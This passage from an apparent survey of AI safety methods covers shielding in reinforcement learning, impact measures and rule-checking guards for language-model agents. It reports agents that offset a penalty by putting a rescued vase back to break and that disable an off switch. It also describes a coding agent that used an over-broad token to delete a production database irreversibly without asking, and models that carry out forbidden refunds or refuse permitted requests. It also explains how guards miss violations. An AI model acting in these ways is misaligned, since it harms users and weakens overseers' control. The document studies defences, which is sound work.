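In the vase experiment by Krakovna and colleagues, a penalty led to the harm it was meant to prevent. A vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. An agent without a penalty rescued the vase and scored 0.98 out of 1. Some agents that were penalized for changing what would have happened without them scored 0. They took the vase off, collected the reward, and put it back on the belt to break. They did this because the vase would have broken without them, so leaving it intact counted as a side effect at every remaining step.

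A budget on the same cost would create the same incentive. If each step with a rescued vase had a cost of 1 and the budget were 5, the agent would have to let the vase break soon after rescuing it to stay within the budget. The stepwise inaction baseline removed this offsetting in the experiment because each change then added to the cost only once.

In another test, the agent could disable an off switch that would stop it before it reached its goal. When the baseline was the agent doing nothing since the start, agents whose penalty counted only losses of ability disabled the switch, which did not reduce their abilities. Agents whose penalty also counted gains left it alone. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can make the agent less able to bring about changes that people want.

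The agents that broke the vase had correctly minimised the cost their designers gave them, which shows that an agent can exploit a cost function without any error in its training. These experiments used small gridworlds and penalties, so they do not show how often agents would exploit a budget in practice.

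## What happens when the model is wrong or no safe action is left?

Even when the hospital has written the right rule and a shield enforces it, the robot can still block the corridor if the designers computed the shield from a faulty model. Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantees are always relative to its model. A shield can keep the agent out of every state labelled "collision", but it cannot make a vision system classify an object correctly, and it gives no protection in a state that the model wrongly labels as harmless.

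### Outcomes missing from the model

The hospital's shield keeps the robot off the ramp because the model includes the chance that the robot slips while reversing. Suppose the designers tested the ramp on a dry day and left slipping out. In their model the robot can always reverse into the hall, so the ramp belongs to the safe set, and the shield blocks only the move from the ramp into the vestibule. On the first wet day, the shield lets the robot drive onto the ramp and reverse, but the robot slips into the vestibule and has to drive into the corridor.

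If the model instead includes a slip that cannot happen, the robot loses some freedom but nobody is endangered. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, prove that extra transitions also leave the agent safe when it cannot observe its full state, even if all the model's probabilities are wrong. If the agent must also reach a goal, the model has to contain all the real transitions and no others, because the only route to the goal might depend on a transition that doesn't exist.

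Designers who are unsure what can happen therefore tend to choose a pessimistic model. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that tested shields in a driving simulator, used a conservative model that matched the simulator most of the time. This was enough to enforce the rule in the experiments, but each new application needs its own tuning, and allowing for delayed observations made the shield more cautious. According to the thesis, the shield's behaviour is also undefined in situations the model excludes.

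A program can check the model's assumptions while the agent runs. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that expresses the assumptions as logical formulas, detects when an observation contradicts one, repairs the formulas and computes a new shield. In the hospital, this method could add slipping to the model after the robot first slips, but the robot would already be in the vestibule.

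### Probabilities estimated from a few trials

A probabilistic shield also depends on estimates of how likely each outcome is. Suppose the robot slips in 1% of its attempts to reverse, and the designers watch ten attempts. There is a 90% chance that they see no slip and estimate the risk at zero.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues guard against this with a confidence interval for each probability. After $n$ trials without a slip, the upper end of their interval is

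$$1 - (\tau/2)^{1/n},$$

where $\tau$ is the accepted chance that the interval is wrong. With $\tau = 0.05$, the upper end is 31% after 10 trials, 5% after 72 and 0.4% after 1,000. A shield that assumes the worst case and allows a risk of 5% would therefore keep the robot off the ramp until it had reversed 72 times without slipping. The upper end never reaches zero, so no number of trials can prove that a slip is impossible. To rule one out, the designers have to assume that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability.

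The researchers sampled each action in each state between 10 and 20,000 times. With small and moderate samples, shields built from single best estimates often missed the required level of safety, although their agents earned high rewards. The worst-case shields met it, but their agents earned less when data was scarce. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the requirement. Each safety figure comes from 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs, and that is too few episodes to detect rare violations.

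### Misread sensors

A shield checks actions against the agent's current state, which sensor readings don't always determine. When they don't, the method of Carr and colleagues tracks every state that fits the observations so far and allows an action only if it is safe from all of them. If a robot cannot distinguish two junctions, and driving forward from one leads to danger, the shield blocks that action at both.

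Carr and colleagues tested this on six grid tasks, including one with a rover that received noisy readings of its position and battery. Over 5,000 episodes of learning, an agent without a shield committed 3,153 violations on average, while the shielded agent committed none. The extra caution can slow an agent down, but the agent can sometimes reduce it by gathering information. In one task, the shield blocked two directions because a pursuing robot might have been there, and the agent scanned the grid instead of moving.

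This method requires a model of what the sensors can report in each state, which nobody has for a neural network that interprets camera images. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) use conformal prediction instead. They compare the network's past outputs with the true positions, then replace each estimate with a set of positions that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows only actions that are acceptable from every position in the set.

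The shield was tested on a small simulated robot that stood in for an aeroplane following the centre line of a taxiway. Raising the chosen probability from 95% to 99.5% made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far. But it also enlarged the sets of possible positions, and the shield more often found no action that suited every position. At 95%, the robot completed more runs than with a shield that treated the camera's estimates as correct. At the higher settings it often completed fewer, because it got stuck.

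The formal guarantee is weaker than these results might suggest. It requires calibration images like those the shielded robot will see, but the researchers took theirs from random positions on the taxiway. Their bound for a whole run holds only if the sensors are perfect and the agent never gets stuck. It limits the probability of failure within $n$ steps to $1-(1-\lambda)^n$, where $\lambda$ is the highest risk the shield accepts for an action. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and 30 steps, the bound is 96%.

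### Other agents and changing conditions

Designers can treat people and other robots as opponents, as with the second drone in the delivery test, but this shrinks the safe set. If a visitor could push the robot from the next room into the corridor, the next room would be unsafe too. If the opponents can force a violation from every state, no shield exists, and Könighofer and colleagues recommend lowering the safety requirement where possible.

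*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that generates the model automatically from grid environments, including one in which an opponent hunts the agent, so users do not have to write or inspect the model. This works because the environment's code defines everything that can happen in the grid, and no such code exists for a hospital.

Conditions can also change after training, for example when a robot carries a heavier load or drives on a wet floor. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, estimate such changes from the robot's recent movements. Their shield predicts the next state $\hat{s}'$ for several candidate actions and scores each one:

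$$\text{score}(a) = \nu(\hat{s}') - 2L\,\Gamma_t.$$

Here $\nu$ is the distance from danger, $L$ limits how fast that distance can change with the state, and $\Gamma_t$ is a bound on the prediction error. The bound grows when recent predictions have been poor. The shield allows actions with a positive score. With a predicted distance of 0.5, $L = 1$ and an error bound of 0.1, the score is 0.3. If the floor becomes slippery and the error bound rises to 0.3, the score falls to −0.1 and the shield blocks the action.

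If a safe action exists at every step, the average share of unsafe steps is at most the probability that the error exceeds its bound. The researchers set this probability to 2%, which allows an average of 20 unsafe steps per 1,000. They trained simulated robots with varying gravity, friction and mass, then tested them with values outside the training range and with more obstacles. Combined with a training method that discourages costly actions, the shield gave a better balance of reward and safety than six other methods, even though those methods received the true values as input. The shield increased running time by 5% to 45%.

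The method needs earlier data, in this case 1,000 recorded episodes. It usually looks only one or two steps ahead because prediction errors accumulate, so it can miss dead ends like the vestibule. Kwon and colleagues also warn of "false confidence" if users rely on the shield in conditions the earlier data did not cover.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) starts from a mathematical proof that covers a range of unknown values, and updates the shield as measurements arrive. Some of its experiments use a safety budget of $10^{-7}$ per episode. Very large budgets could lead to crashes, according to the paper.

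### Harm beyond the horizon

Even a correct model fails to warn of harm that lies further ahead than the shield looks. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in several environments. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, then follows it for 100 steps. In "gravity", it earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it. The table shows averages over 100 repetitions:

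| Steps the shield looks ahead | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 50 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 13.2% | 19.36 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

In crossroads, 40.1% of episodes were unsafe both with a shield that looked 75 steps ahead and with no shield. A designer who tested horizons of 6, 50 and 75 steps would have seen no sign that a longer one would help. In gravity, each increase in the horizon made the agent safer but reduced its reward. Going from 100 to 200 steps cut the share of unsafe episodes by 2.5 percentage points and the reward by 85%.

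### Learning a shield by trial

Brorholt and colleagues gave their program the possible transitions and unsafe states, and it estimated the probabilities for the learned shields while the agent learned. In gravity, an agent without a shield learned a policy that was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. A learned shield with a horizon of 100 reduced this to 4.0%, about the same as the 4.5% for a shield that used the true probabilities. But the agent earned only 8.27 with the learned shield, compared with 19.86 with the other.

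A cautious shield learned this way blocks actions known to be dangerous and actions that haven't been tried often enough to judge. If the agent always obeys the shield, it never collects the data that might show the second group is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its steps and choose at random from all actions. When they made exploration obey the shield, the agent stopped trying new actions once it had found a permitted route, and in two environments it missed better routes.

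The hospital robot would have to drive onto the ramp repeatedly to learn how often it slips, and every slip would block the corridor. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) aims to stop an agent from repeating a catastrophic mistake, but the agent has to make the mistake once. *FAITH* (2026), a method for robots with many moving parts, retains records of earlier unsafe moves so that the learned safety filter still recognises them as the agent's behaviour changes. The agent must first make those moves too, at least in a simulator.

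In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) avoid new trials by building the shield from existing records. In most of their tests, this prevented the program from computing an unsafe policy. They too assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible and which states are unsafe. If the records come from a cautious policy, they contain little about risky actions, and a worst-case shield will keep blocking those actions. The hospital could also measure slipping on a test ramp that leads nowhere, if the ramp's surface is similar enough.

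### When every action is blocked

A shield's guarantee covers only agents that start inside the safe set. The proof in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, requires a first state for which the safety controller has a proven fallback action. An agent can end up outside the safe set because of any of the errors described above, or because somebody places it there.

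Könighofer and colleagues suggest a fixed response, such as braking or landing, or allowing only the safest action available. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains a separate fallback policy. Its filter searches for the action closest to the agent's choice that passes a learned safety test. If it finds none, the fallback policy takes control. For agents that get stuck, Scarbro and colleagues mention taking another sensor reading, halting, raising an alarm or returning control to a person. They add that getting stuck can be an early warning that the system should no longer run by itself.

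Always allowing the safest action keeps the agent moving, but the safest action may still be very dangerous. In the vestibule, the only action is to drive into the corridor. A fixed risk limit makes a guarantee possible, but can leave the agent with no allowed action. The shield of Brorholt and colleagues normally allows an action if the risk of a violation within its horizon is at most 5%. If no action qualifies, it allows every action whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest available. In a task where an aircraft had to avoid another plane, the shield mostly used this fallback, and the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. Worst-case estimates contributed to the problem by making less explored routes look riskier, so the shield kept the agent on a familiar, imperfect route.

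Stopping as a fallback can itself break a rule, as when a monitor cuts the robot's power in the corridor. In the taxiway model, the aeroplane cannot stop because it moves forward at every step, whichever way it steers. Designers therefore have to model stopping and its consequences, as they would for any other action.

### Plans cut off halfway

The safe set assumes that the agent continues to act. If someone switches the agent off or its battery fails partway through a plan, the state at that moment becomes the final one. For example, the agent that deletes *paper.tex* and intends to write it back would leave the file deleted if it stopped between those two steps.

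Yudkowsky (2016), in *Abortable plans*, distinguishes between switching an agent off and aborting its plan. In his example, an AI told to paint a car pink builds self-replicating nanomachines to do it. A shutdown button stops the AI, but the nanomachines may keep going. For an abort button to work, the AI must already have built the nanomachines to destroy themselves on command at any time. The unfinished plan and the abort procedure together should then have minimal impact on the world.

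In an online discussion of attainable utility preservation, participants considered the order in which an agent builds a nuclear reactor. The finished reactor is the same either way, but if the agent builds the dangerous parts before the safety features, an interruption leaves a reactor without safety features. One participant liked that the method distinguishes the two orders, because otherwise it would accept plans that are low-impact only if nobody interrupts them. Another objected that harmless plans often begin like harmful ones. For example, downloading a film and taking over the world can both start with connecting to the internet. But stopping partway through a download does no harm, so a test of what happens after an interruption would allow the download and reject the half-built reactor.

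An ordinary shield does not apply this test. Under the rule "no meltdown", a running reactor without cooling belongs to the safe set as long as the agent can still add the cooling in time. To cover interruptions, the designer has to make "stopping from here is harmless" part of the rule. Let $E_0$ be the set of unsafe states, and compute

$$E_{k+1} = E_k \cup \{\, s : \text{Post}(s,\text{stop}) \cap E_k \neq \emptyset \,\}$$

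until the set stops growing. This is the usual calculation for a shield, except that the agent has only one action. The final set $E$ contains every state in which stopping could lead to harm, and the new rule forbids all of them.

If the agent can stop at any time, the new rule also removes dead ends. Stopping in a state outside $E$ never leads into $E$, so the shield always has a fallback action, provided the model describes stopping correctly.

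The drawback is that the agent may not begin anything it would have to finish. If the robot needs one minute to cross the corridor and may not block it for more than two minutes at a time, an ordinary shield lets it cross, but the stricter rule does not, because a robot that stopped halfway would stay there for longer than two minutes. An abort procedure restores some freedom. If the designer replaces "stop" in the calculation with "drive to the nearest exit, then stop", the robot may cross, because it can always get out in time. This keeps the corridor clear if an operator presses the abort button, but not if the battery dies, so the designer has to decide which interruptions the rule should cover.

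### Removing the shield

The agent's own habits matter when a shield fails or someone removes it. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared agents trained with and without a shield by running each for 1,000 games. All of them performed about equally well with a shield on, but without one, the agent trained unshielded outperformed all those trained with a shield, including some that had received a penalty of 100 for every blocked action. The paper suggests that those agents learned less from the penalty because it applied to actions that could lead to a violation, not just to those that immediately caused one.

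Carr and colleagues removed the shield after 1,000 episodes, either suddenly or by applying it with a gradually falling probability. The table shows the average number of violations across their six tasks:

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

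Removing the shield gradually works much better because the agent occasionally takes an action the shield would have blocked and experiences the consequences, while the shield still prevents most such actions. According to the paper's abstract, agents remain safe after this kind of training, but the table shows a few violations even in the best case.

Other researchers plan to keep the shield on permanently. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained behind a safety filter can still learn the best safe behaviour, but the proof applies to the agent and the filter together. *Turning Safety into Competence* uses the same filter in training and in operation, so that the agent learns to avoid unnecessary corrections. *FAITH* also deploys the agent with its filter, and the agent receives no reward or penalty for safety. If a sensor fault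 disables the filter, an agent trained like this may not have learned to stay out of the corridor.

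## Do these methods work on language-model agents?

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to Euronews (2026), the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task when it chose to "fix" a problem by wiping the data, without asking anyone. The outage lasted more than 30 hours. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, as saying that three months of reservations were gone and that the agent afterwards listed the safety rules it had violated.

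Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent found an access token on the user's computer and sent a delete request directly to Railway's servers. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, far more than the task required. The deletion ran immediately and could not be undone, although the same action in Railway's dashboard had a 48-hour delay. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reported. Comparing the database before the task and after the recovery would therefore show little or no harm, despite the outage.

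Language-model agents act through tool calls, which are requests to other software that specify a tool name and arguments, such as "read order 123". Nobody has a complete model of what each call can lead to in a company's computer systems, so a designer can rarely compute a safe set. The rules usually come from policies written in ordinary English, and someone has to translate them into logic.

### Checking each call against a log

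Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, introduced in December 2025, checks each tool call before execution. It keeps a log in which every entry records the tool, its arguments, its output, and any facts about the database that the rules refer to. Developers write rules about this log. The most useful kind says that one call must come before another:

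$$\forall t:\ \big(\text{call}_t = P \,\land\, \varphi_1\big) \ \rightarrow\ \exists\, t' < t:\ \big(\text{call}_{t'} = P' \,\land\, \varphi_2\big).$$

In words, whenever the agent calls tool $P$ under condition $\varphi_1$, it must already have made a call to tool $P'$ that meets condition $\varphi_2$. An "after" rule is the same except that $t' > t$, so the agent must make the call to $P'$ later. Other rules restrict a tool's arguments, for example by banning the deletion of a certain folder.

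Agent-C handles each call as follows:

1. The language model proposes a call.
2. Agent-C looks up the database facts that the rules need.
3. It adds the call provisionally to the log and translates the log and the rules into a logical formula.
4. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, determines whether any continuation of the log would satisfy all the rules.
5. If one exists, the call runs. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

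To regenerate a call, Agent-C can rewind the text to just before the tool's name and continue from there if the model's weights are public. With commercial models, it has to resend the whole prompt because providers do not reveal the probabilities that rewinding requires. With the small open model Qwen3-8B, rewinding used up to 40% fewer input tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) than resending the prompt. It also raised the share of shop tasks completed within the rules from 36.5% to 42.1%. If several attempts fail, Agent-C adds an error message for the model before the next attempt.

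One of the policies in the experiments requires a shop's agent to confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. The formal rule says that before reading an order, the agent must have looked up a user by email address. The lookup must have succeeded, the order must exist, and it must belong to the user found. In a test case, a customer named Sofia Li wants to return a camera from order W8855135:

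| Log so far | Proposed call | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| empty | read order W8855135 | refused, because no lookup came before it |
| empty | look up Li's email address | allowed, and returns her user ID |
| successful lookup | read order W8855135 | allowed, because the order is hers |
| successful lookup | read another customer's order | refused, because the owner is someone else |

The solver refuses the first call because no later action can put a lookup before it. The rule is a safety property, and adding that call to the log would create a bad prefix. In the same test case, an agent guarded by DynaGuard, a language model that judges calls against a written policy, read the order immediately and disclosed its details.

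### Results on customer-service tasks

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer of an online shop or an airline. They used its 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, and added 34 tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. They measured conformance, the share of tasks in which the agent obeyed the rules, and utility, the share in which it obeyed the rules and completed the task.

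With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% and its utility from 71.8% to 75.2%. For GPT-5, conformance rose from 83.7% to 100% and utility from 66.1% to 70.6%. The table shows the ordinary tasks separately. With Agent-C, conformance was 100% in every row.

| Model and tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Utility without | Utility with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
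| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The overall conformance figures without Agent-C are lower than the shop figures partly because they include the forbidden requests. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed the policy in only 4 of the shop's 17 tasks with forbidden requests, and in 5 it carried out the whole harmful request. In one case it tried to refund a credit card purchase to the customer's PayPal account, which its prompt explicitly prohibited.

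Some of the gain may come from how utility is measured, because a task counts as a failure if the agent breaks a rule to complete it. An agent that completes the same task within the rules scores higher. The gain still shows that refusing calls did not paralyse the agents the way strict constraints sometimes do in reinforcement learning.

The comparison with AgentSpec, an earlier guard, covers only three open Qwen3 models. An AgentSpec rule consists of a triggering event, a condition to check and a response, such as rejecting the call. Averaged over the three models and all tasks, conformance was 38% without a guard, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. With the largest model, utility in the shop was 53.3% under Agent-C and 37.4% under AgentSpec, but on the airline tasks AgentSpec did slightly better, with 38.7% against 35.8%. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves,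 so someone with more experience of that system might have achieved better results with it. Agent-C was slower, taking 480 seconds per ordinary task compared with 409 for AgentSpec and 333 without a guard.

### What 100% means

Full conformance means that no log violated the formal rules. Kamath and colleagues prove this for every run that ends normally, so the experiments mainly confirm that the software does what the proof describes. Full conformance doesn't show that the formal rules match the policy or that the policy covers every harm.

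The rules in the paper illustrate the first of these. The shop's policy lets customers identify themselves by email address or by name and postcode, but the printed rule accepts only the email lookup. Anyone who knows the customer's email address can also satisfy it. The refund policy allows the original payment method or an existing gift card, while the formal condition checks whether the payment method's name contains "gift_card". That condition alone would not stop a refund to somebody else's gift card.

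Some facts appear in the log only if the agent records them. To enforce rules that require a customer's consent, Kamath and colleagues gave the agents an extra tool that records the customer's approval. If an agent used the tool without asking the customer, the log would contain an approval the customer never gave, and the next call would pass the check.

Language models can help translate policy text into formal rules. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the rules, then used them to guard Qwen3-8B on the ordinary shop tasks. Conformance and utility were the same as with the handwritten rules, at 100% and 42.1%. The generated rules differed from the handwritten ones and tended to include unnecessary checks. This result is encouraging for routine policies, but a misreading of the policy that matters only in rare cases could easily go unnoticed in 115 ordinary tasks.

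### Contracts between an agent and its environment

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, September 2026) presents ContrAgent, which expresses policies as contracts in linear temporal logic on finite sequences. Each contract has an assumption, which describes what the environment must provide, such as valid information about who may approve a refund, and a guarantee, which describes what the agent must then do. If something goes wrong, an operator can see which part failed.

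One guarantee in the paper requires approval before any refund and limits the amount to \$42. If the agent proposes a \$50 refund after approval, ContrAgent rejects the call before it runs and can return a message suggesting what to do instead. A contract can also redirect the call to a safer alternative or refer the decision to a person.

ContrAgent keeps the part of each rule that remains to be satisfied and updates it after every event, rather than solving a new formula over the whole log at each call. The time per check therefore does not grow with the length of the log. In one set of tests, ContrAgent added 0.16 milliseconds per call.

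Xiao and colleagues used SOPBench, which tests whether agents follow operating procedures in seven settings, including a bank, a library and a hotel. Success is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks it correctly did not carry out. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 40 tasks in each setting:

| Method | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
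| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Putting the procedure in the prompt became less effective as the procedure got longer. For tasks with ten or more constraints, success fell to 18% because the agent refused permitted requests. ContrAgent kept success at 77% or higher at every procedure length. With a weaker version of the model, safety fell to 45% when the procedure was in the prompt but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. The weaker model's success with ContrAgent fell to 68%, since a guard doesn't make a model better at the task. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent grew out of.

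In a separate test, the researchers ran the contracts over 5,435 recorded runs that the benchmark classed as unsafe, and the contracts detected 75.1% of them. Correcting the most influential observation in every run raised the detection rate only to 75.4%. The researchers conclude that the remaining quarter went undetected because the contracts did not cover those violations.

ContrAgent can also check finished runs, where it found violations that a score based on the final state had missed. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, the older model Claude 3.7 reached the right final database state four times in a row on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the setting. When the runs also had to be free of violations, the figure was 0% in all three settings. Most of the drop came from a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, and breaking it is hardly harmful. Without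 that rule, the figures were 59%, 26% and 19%. Other violations were more serious. In 46% of its telecom runs that reached the right state, o4-mini took an action before looking up the customer's data usage.

In these experiments, a language model drafted the contracts as formulas with blanks. A fixed program filled the blanks with observations that ContrAgent can check, and the system then translated each formula back into English for a person to review. Xiao and colleagues leave the correctness of fully automatic translation to future work.

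### A possible future is not a safe one

Agent-C checks whether the log $\tau$ with the proposed call $a$ added has some continuation $w$ that satisfies the rules $\Psi$:

$$\exists w:\ \tau\, a\, w \models \Psi.$$

A shield's test is stricter because the agent must be able to keep the rules whatever the environment does. This matters when the environment can block the continuation that the solver found.

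Suppose a rule requires an agent that takes a booking system offline to bring it back online later. Agent-C allows the call that takes the system offline because the log could still continue with a call that brings it back. If the restart needs a password that the agent doesn't have, the system stays offline. Agent-C detects the unmet obligation when the agent tries to end the session and marks the run as an error, but bookings have already stopped. A shield whose model of the environment included the password requirement would have refused the first call.

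For the same reason, the solver would let the hospital robot enter the vestibule, since nothing in the log says that the door locks.

Agent-C does look ahead for dead ends that follow from the rules themselves. If another rule banned the call that brings the system back online, no continuation would comply, and Agent-C would refuse to take the system offline. ContrAgent's reports of violations are always correct, but Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they can come some time after compliance becomes impossible.

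Predicting what will happen in the world requires some model of it. Xiao and colleagues mention ProbGuard, which is closer to a probabilistic shield. It learns a model of an agent's behaviour, estimates the risk of a future violation, and intervenes when that risk exceeds a threshold.

### Calls that are hard to undo

A guard that knows which calls are irreversible may not need to predict everything a call leads to. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) gives every tool one of four labels. A "pure" tool only calculates, and a "read" tool looks at data. Tools marked "write" change something in a way that someone can fix afterwards, while the effects of "destructive" tools are permanent. The label depends on the consequences. Sending an email is destructive, even though it only adds a message to a mailbox, because the recipient may have read it.

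A run is safe in this scheme if it meets three conditions:

- The user has confirmed every destructive call.
- The agent has not repeated any write that would have an additional effect, such as creating the same appointment twice.
- The agent has read the relevant data before changing it.

A program can check these conditions by replaying the calls. In one set of test tasks, an untrained Qwen3-4B model deleted something or sent a message without confirmation 94 times.

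Kovalenko and Redchych also describe POLAR, a 2026 guard that blocks calls whose actions are hard to reverse. Such guards need reliable labels. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets providers label their tools as destructive, but these labels are only advisory. A census of 98,291 tools found that such labels are widespread but too coarse to describe what a call does.

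In the PocketOS case, a rule that the user must confirm destructive calls would have covered the deletion if the guard had recognised it as destructive. The agent sent the deletion command inside a web request rather than through a tool called "delete database", so a guard that checked only the tool's name might have let it through. The guard would have had to inspect the arguments, or Railway would have had to enforce the rule on its own servers.

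Railway changed its servers so that all deletions, including those requested by agents, take effect only after 48 hours. In Kovalenko and Redchych's terms, this turns a destructive call into a write. The delay applies however the agent sends the request. It protects the data, but it prevents an outage only if the database keeps running in the meantime.

Guards against irreversible calls can miss temporary harm, as can relative reachability, which counts only lost options. An agent that switches a booking system off for an hour and then on again makes two reversible calls. The guard allows both, although customers cannot book during that hour. To prevent this, somebody has to write a rule about the outage itself.

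### Training the limit into the model

Developers can also train the model to keep within a limit. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, applied the constrained Markov decision process to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce those they prefer. The method asks people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. One network learns a reward $R(x,y)$ for the helpfulness of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and another learns a cost $C(x,y)$. In simplified form, training then solves

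$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le 0,$$

with a multiplier $\lambda$ that rises while the average cost is too high. The expectation averages over prompts and answers.

In practice, training of this kind also penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With $\beta$ for the weight of that penalty, the best policy for a fixed $\lambda$ is

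$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{(R(x,y)-\lambda C(x,y))/\beta}.$$

This removes the tie that made a fixed penalty useless in the corridor example. Suppose the robot originally takes each route half the time, and $\beta = 1$. At $\lambda = 1$, it still takes the short route half the time, and at $\lambda \approx 1.27$, it takes it a quarter of the time, as the one-minute budget requires. One-shot safety alignment, a 2024 successor, uses this formula to calculate the multiplier before training, instead of alternating between updating the policy and updating the multiplier.

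Averaging causes a further problem in Safe RLHF because costs can be negative. The cost network gives harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. Suppose a model receives two prompts equally often. It answers the first with an extremely cautious refusal, which has a cost of $-3$, and the second with a harmful answer, which has a cost of $2$. The average is $-0.5$, so the model meets a limit of zero. If costs could not be negative, the same limit would have ruled out the harmful answer.

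The paper introducing rectified policy optimization, another method from 2024, calls this "safety compensation". It reports that models trained with a limit on the average cost could be too restrictive on some prompts and still unsafe on others. The method applies the limit to each prompt separately and counts only the positive part of the cost, $\max(0, C)$. In the example, the refusal now counts as 0 and the harmful answer as 2. The average is 1, so the model no longer meets the limit, and making the refusal more cautious would not help. In the paper's experiments, this method made models safer than training with an averaged limit.

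A limit learned in training may not carry over to new situations. Kovalenko and Redchych trained small models on examples in which an agent used its tools correctly and asked for confirmation when necessary. Qwen3-4B's task completion rose from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task and from 74% to 83% in an online shop with unfamiliar tools. The habit of asking for confirmation before a destructive call transferred less well. The models had partly learned to associate asking with the names of particular tools, and adding labels to the descriptions of unfamiliar tools helped only a little. Extra training against examples of bad calls worked no better than further training on good ones.

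Safe RLHF and the two successors described here also score one answer at a time. A database deletion is one call in a long task, and its harm may depend on what the agent did in earlier calls, such as whether it made a backup. To limit such harm over a whole run, developers would have to assign each call a cost based on its context and train on the total.

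## Can constraints replace final-state impact measures?

Relative reachability does not penalize the hospital robot for blocking the corridor for 4 minutes, but a budget or an "always" rule covers the blockage. If nobody wrote a rule about doors, only the impact measure detects the damage to the fire door. Constraints and impact measures therefore cannot replace each other. The table compares them on five kinds of harm.

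| Kind of harm | Impact measure | Budget on cumulative cost | Always rule with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing harm, such as a blocked corridor | little or no penalty | counts it, if it has a cost | prevents it, if a rule names it |
| Damage that the agent later repairs | no penalty once repaired | full cost, repaired or not | prevents the damage, if a rule names it |
| Lasting damage that nobody listed | penalises it, if the state records it | no cost | no protection |
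| Damage that the task requires | allows it for a large enough reward | allows it if it fits the budget | forbids it without an exception |
| Rare disaster | small expected penalty | small expected cost | prevents it, if the model includes it |

The advantage of impact measures in the third row is limited. With an impact measure, the designer doesn't have to decide that oxygen hoses matter, but still has to include their condition in the state description.

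Impact measures also treat harmful and harmless changes alike. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant and receives a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one reaction produces 5 kg of toxic waste and another produces 8 kg of oxygen, with the same output otherwise. Any penalty or budget on mass favours the toxic reaction. A rule against releasing the toxic substance would select the other reaction, but writing that rule requires knowing which substance is toxic.

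Whether damage counts as repaired can also depend on what people value. Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, uses a bucket of water as an example. An agent that empties the bucket and refills it has undone the change if somebody just needs water, but not if that particular water had sentimental value.

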